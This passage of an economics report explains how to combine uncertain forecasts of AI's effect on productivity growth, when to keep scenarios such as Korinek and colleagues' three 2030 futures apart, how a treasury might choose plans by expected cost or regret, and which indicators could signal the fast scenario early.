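Pooling the groups requires a range for each one, and most of the estimates don't have one. The OECD team's 2025 range of 0.4 to 1.3 is a reasonable stand-in if a planner treats it as an 80% range, which the OECD team did not claim. Most of these estimates come from multiplying uncertain inputs, so it makes sense to treat errors as ratios. The OECD range runs from its centre divided by 1.8 to its centre multiplied by 1.8, and each group gets a range with the same proportions. Using ratios also avoids implying a substantial chance that AI reduces productivity growth, as a bell curve centred on 0.15 would.

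The combined range should be widened to correct for past overconfidence. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, panelists' ranges for growth nearly two years ahead needed to be 1.9 times as wide. On a ratio scale, the same correction raises the factor of 1.8 to the power of 1.9, which gives about 3.1.

| Combined forecast, in points a year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
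| Quantile average, not widened | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Linear pool, not widened | 0.16 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Linear pool of widened ranges | 0.12 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Linear pool, widened afterwards | 0.05 | 0.57 | 3.8 |

Individual ranges should be widened before they are pooled. The factor of 1.9 measures how much too narrow individual ranges were, and a pool already includes the disagreement between groups, so widening it afterwards counts some of the same uncertainty twice. The third row is therefore the better answer, with AI adding about half a point a year and an 80% range from roughly 0.1 to 2.2. A planner who thinks AI estimates are better calibrated than the SPF was should use an estimate closer to the second row.

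The range is wide, but the outcome could still fall outside it because of errors that all the groups share. For instance, the outdated inputs described earlier probably make most of the groups' estimates too low. Combining the forecasts can't reveal that, so updating the inputs is worth more effort than refining the weights.

The final distribution also gives AI about a 0.3% chance of adding ten or more percentage points to annual growth. That number comes from the shape of the curves, not from any forecaster, because the procedure had already discarded the only two models in which growth takes off.

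## When should forecasts be kept apart as scenarios?

If half of credible forecasters expect the economy to grow by 2% next year and half expect 10%, the average is 6%, which none of them expects. A linear pool, which averages the forecasters' probability distributions, would keep both peaks. But most budgets start from a single growth rate, and whether 6% is a bad rate to use depends on the decision.

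If forecasts of 2% and 10% are equally likely to be right, their average of 6% is fine for a finance ministry that only needs to know its expected tax revenue, which rises roughly in proportion to GDP. The average is also the best figure to prepare for when the loss from a mistake rises with the square of its size. Preparing for 6% means missing by four points either way, for a loss of 16 units. Preparing for 2% means missing by either zero or eight points, for an average loss of 32 units.

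An average of forecasts is a poor guide when a compromise between the plans suited to each forecast would be useless. Suppose a government must decide whether to replace unemployment insurance with a permanent income for everyone. Unemployment insurance may work well at 2% growth and the permanent income at 10%, while combining half of each may not work at either rate.

### Three versions of 2030

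Planners who don't want to average forecasts can work out several futures separately and test their plans against each one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does the first part of this for the United States. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Economists including Acemoglu and Cunningham commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse the conclusions.

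The paper runs one model three times with different assumptions about AI. Nearly two thirds of workers are in "cognitive" jobs, such as management, sales and office work, which AI can affect directly. AI affects the rest, such as electricians, only through the wider economy.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumed for 2030* | | | |
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
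| Share of those tasks on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each such task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

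The core of the model is close to Acemoglu's multiplication. Multiplying the first three assumptions by labour's 60% share of income, with the gain per task in logarithms, gives TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.2% and 14% in the three scenarios, compared with 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% in the full model. Each of these assumptions differs by at most a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but their product differs by a factor of 20.

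Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say they are not predictions. The scenarios all start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

The results also depend on assumptions that the three scenarios share. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% above the no-AI path, but it would be 21% above if the supply of capital responded less to higher returns, and 43% above if it responded without limit. The model has no capable robots and no recessions. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, it also does not account for whether anyone can afford to buy what the economy produces. That omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

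According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers thought the extreme case was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.

Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, presented a much narrower exercise in a March speech, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane 2026). The bank's staff vary the share of GDP exposed to AI and the pace of adoption. The exposed share is 40% or 50%, and either stays there or rises by ten points over a decade. Adoption either follows the pattern of earlier technologies or continues at the faster pace of ChatGPT's first three years. AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth with slow adoption and 0.3 to 0.4 with fast adoption. Lane did not say how likely each pace of adoption is.

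The European scenarios differ by only a factor of two because they all assume a 40% productivity gain on exposed tasks. The American scenarios vary the gain as well. The distance between the lowest and highest scenarios depends on which assumptions the modellers chose to vary, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of uncertainty.

### Should scenarios come with odds?

The best reason to keep scenarios apart is that the same growth rate can have different causes and call for different policies. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, models a broad productivity boom, a boom that disrupts the labour market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. Longer lives raise GDP if people work longer, but they also raise spending on pensions. A budget office that averaged the four scenarios could not tell which costs to expect. Anthropic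 also sorts its policy ideas by scenario, listing taxes on automation as a possibility under moderate disruption and public wealth funds under faster change.

*Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking commentary on how the US Federal Reserve should deal with AI, describes two opposite mistakes a central bank could make. If AI raises the economy's capacity and the Fed doesn't notice, it may raise interest rates to stop a boom that isn't inflationary. If AI disappoints after a surge of investment, the Fed may overestimate capacity and keep rates too low. The Fed can't judge from an average growth forecast how bad either mistake would be.

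Forecasts may also need to be kept apart when an error in one direction would do more harm than a similar error in the other. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the British government's official forecasts, must publish one central forecast because it has a legal duty to judge whether the government will meet its budget targets. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) says its analysis of alternatives is as important as that forecast. If productivity growth were half a percentage point lower than forecast, borrowing could be £40 billion higher, while half a point of extra growth could make it £50 billion lower. Because the government expects to meet its main target by only £15 billion, the lower growth could force it to raise taxes or cut spending, while the higher growth would not force any change.

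Scenarios are sometimes useful without probabilities. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reports that the Bank may add an AI shock to its stress tests of commercial banks. A stress test measures whether a bank would survive a shock, which doesn't depend on how likely the shock is. Probabilities are also unnecessary when one action is best in every scenario. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) published three scenarios for a war-driven rise in energy prices, and its staff "do not assign any probabilities" to them. The ECB raised interest rates that month, and its *Economic Bulletin Issue 4, 2026* (2026) called the decision "robust across a range of scenarios".

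When the best action differs between scenarios, publishing them without probabilities lets planners pick whichever is convenient. A minister who wants to spend more can budget for the fast scenario, and one who wants to avoid a fight over unemployment benefits can cite the slow one, without either contradicting the published scenarios. Other readers will treat the middle scenario as the forecast, though nobody claimed it was the most likely. The survey of US adults that accompanies the Anthropic model encourages this, because the typical respondent's answers produce results close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario, but that doesn't mean it has a 10% chance of happening.

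Institutions have also found it hard to present scenarios without saying how likely they are. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, later called the mild energy scenario unlikely, according to the news service Newsquawk. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank of England replaced its single forecast with three scenarios in April, but by July the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection alongside the scenarios.

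The obvious remedy is to publish probabilities with the scenarios, as Karger and colleagues did. Critics can then dispute the numbers, and later events can count for or against them. The probabilities may be poor, but leaving them out doesn't avoid the problem because, as AI Frontiers argues, every budget and pension rule already assumes one of the futures. A treasury that doesn't prepare for the fast scenario is acting as if that scenario's probability were below a threshold it can calculate.

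### A treasury with three plans

A treasury might have to decide this year what to do about possible job losses from AI. Economic growth stays at 2% in its slow scenario, while in its fast scenario growth reaches 10% and many office workers lose their jobs. The treasury can wait and keep the present unemployment insurance. It can prepare by paying for the staff, software and draft laws that would let it expand support within months. Or it can expand support and retraining now.

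The economists in the Karger survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average, and the treasury uses that figure as the probability of the fast world. A plan's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best plan for the world that occurs.

| Plan | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Expected cost | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 42 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
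| Prepare | 50 | 100 | 57 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Expand now | 150 | 50 | 136 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

*Invented costs, in billions of dollars.*

Waiting has the lowest expected cost, at 42 (14% of 300), but preparing has the smallest worst-case regret. A treasury that averaged the two scenarios first would plan for 3.1% growth and might consider only waiting.

The choice between waiting and preparing flips at the probability $p$ where their expected costs are equal:

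$$300p = 50(1-p) + 100p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.2$$

Above 20%, the treasury should prepare, and above 67% it should expand now. In general, preparing is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+s}$$

where $c$ is the extra cost of preparing if the fast world never comes and $s$ is the saving if it does. Here $c$ is 50 and $s$ is 200. The treasury therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance is 12% or 16%, only whether it is above 20%.

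That is still a close call. The median economist on the February panel gave rapid progress exactly 20%. But both surveys asked about AI's abilities, and most of the economists expected much less than 10% growth even if progress is rapid. By their forecasts, the chance of this treasury's fast world is well below 14%, so the treasury should wait unless waiting would do more damage in a fast world than the table assumes. If waiting would cost 500 in that world instead of 300, the threshold falls to 11%, so a new estimate of the damage can change the decision, just as a new estimate of the odds can.

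Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret means nobody has to defend a probability. But it is a poor rule on its own, because the treasury would prepare even if the fast world had one chance in a thousand. The choice can also change when someone adds a bad option. Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth plan that costs 400 in the slow world and earns 100 in the fast one. Its worst regret is 400, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it adds 150 to the regret of every other plan in the fast world, which raises the worst regret of preparing to 200. Expanding now still has a worst regret of 150, so it becomes the choice. Comparing expected costs avoids this flaw but requires the odds.

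Waiting also looks better if the treasury can change course. If it could learn which world was coming before choosing, its expected cost would fall from 42 to 7, so perfect early warning would be worth 35. If it learned only after half the damage was done, waiting and then expanding would cost 175 in the fast world, and the warning would be worth only 17.5.

### Signs that could arrive in time

AI Frontiers argues that governments should collect evidence on the points where the extreme forecasts disagree, mostly from data that public agencies already gather, rather than average the forecasts or pick a side.

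| Indicator | Result that would favour the low estimates | Result that would favour the high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wages by occupation | Pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople | Pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain |
| Adoption by sector | Use levels off where licensing and liability rules are strict | Use accelerates in sectors such as health care |
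| Research output | Patents and drug approvals per researcher keep to their old trend | Output rises with computing power instead of the number of researchers |

According to the May 2026 article, the sceptics were ahead on all three, but the effects could take a long time to show.

Adoption should give the earliest signal. The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses about it and publishes results every two weeks. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI use spreads along an S-shaped curve, starting from 10% of the work AI could do in mid-2026. By mid-2027, the share reaches 12% in the modest scenario, 16% in the substantial one and 19% in the extreme one. Over the same year, their inputs imply TFP growth only about a quarter of a percentage point higher in the substantial scenario than in the modest one, a difference national statistics couldn't detect.

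Measures of adoption differ by more than the scenarios do. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by size, yet Korinek and colleagues put the share of suitable work done with AI at only 10%. Lane cites a euro-area survey in which two thirds of firms said their employees used AI but only 7% used it significantly. A planner should therefore follow one measure over time, preferably of hours or tasks. Even a good measure won't show how much AI helps because, as Money and Banking notes, nobody in the United States can yet link a firm's adoption to its prices, staffing and output.

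Wages respond later because firms usually reset pay about once a year and rarely cut it in cash terms. In the model, cognitive workers' wages in 2030 are 0.4% above their no-AI path in the modest scenario and 0.3% below it in the substantial one, a gap too small to notice. Other workers' wages differ more, at 1.1% and 5.9% above. The test AI Frontiers proposes also has a flaw. In the extreme scenario, pay falls for cognitive workers and rises by a third for everyone else, which resembles the pattern that would favour Acemoglu under that test, although GDP is 32% higher. The size of the wage changes is more informative than which occupations gain.

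Research output will probably be the last evidence to arrive. Patents and clinical trials take years, and a count of patents misses much of what scientists discover. In the Anthropic model, AI's help with research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back, though more than one reviewer thought the model underestimated AI's contribution. Weak research output up to 2030 would therefore count against the models in which automated research makes growth explode, but not against a boom from automating office work.

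GDP could mislead in the meantime. Money and Banking calculates that AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to US growth by early 2026. Building data centres raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive, so a strong year could look like the start of the fast scenario. Early estimates of how much the economy can produce are also unreliable. Over 111 quarters, later revisions changed the estimated gap between actual and potential output by 1.2 points on average, and from 2002 to 2014 the first estimates were too pessimistic every time. The productivity figures of the 1990s had a similar problem.

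Unemployment is a clear signal only if the Anthropic model is right. In that model, the rate is 11.9% in the extreme scenario, while the economists in the Karger survey expected the rate to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress.

Money and Banking recommends that the Fed say in advance which evidence would change its odds on each scenario, then report on that evidence regularly. That would make it harder to choose a scenario for convenience, because the Fed would have to explain why it was ignoring its own test. The commentary wants the Fed to do this alongside the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which already publishes experts' odds. Stephen Cecchetti, who co-wrote the commentary, is a member of the panel. The panel is due to end in 2028, just as the paths in the Anthropic model begin to separate. Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*,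 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading, but Anthropic's economists warned that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.
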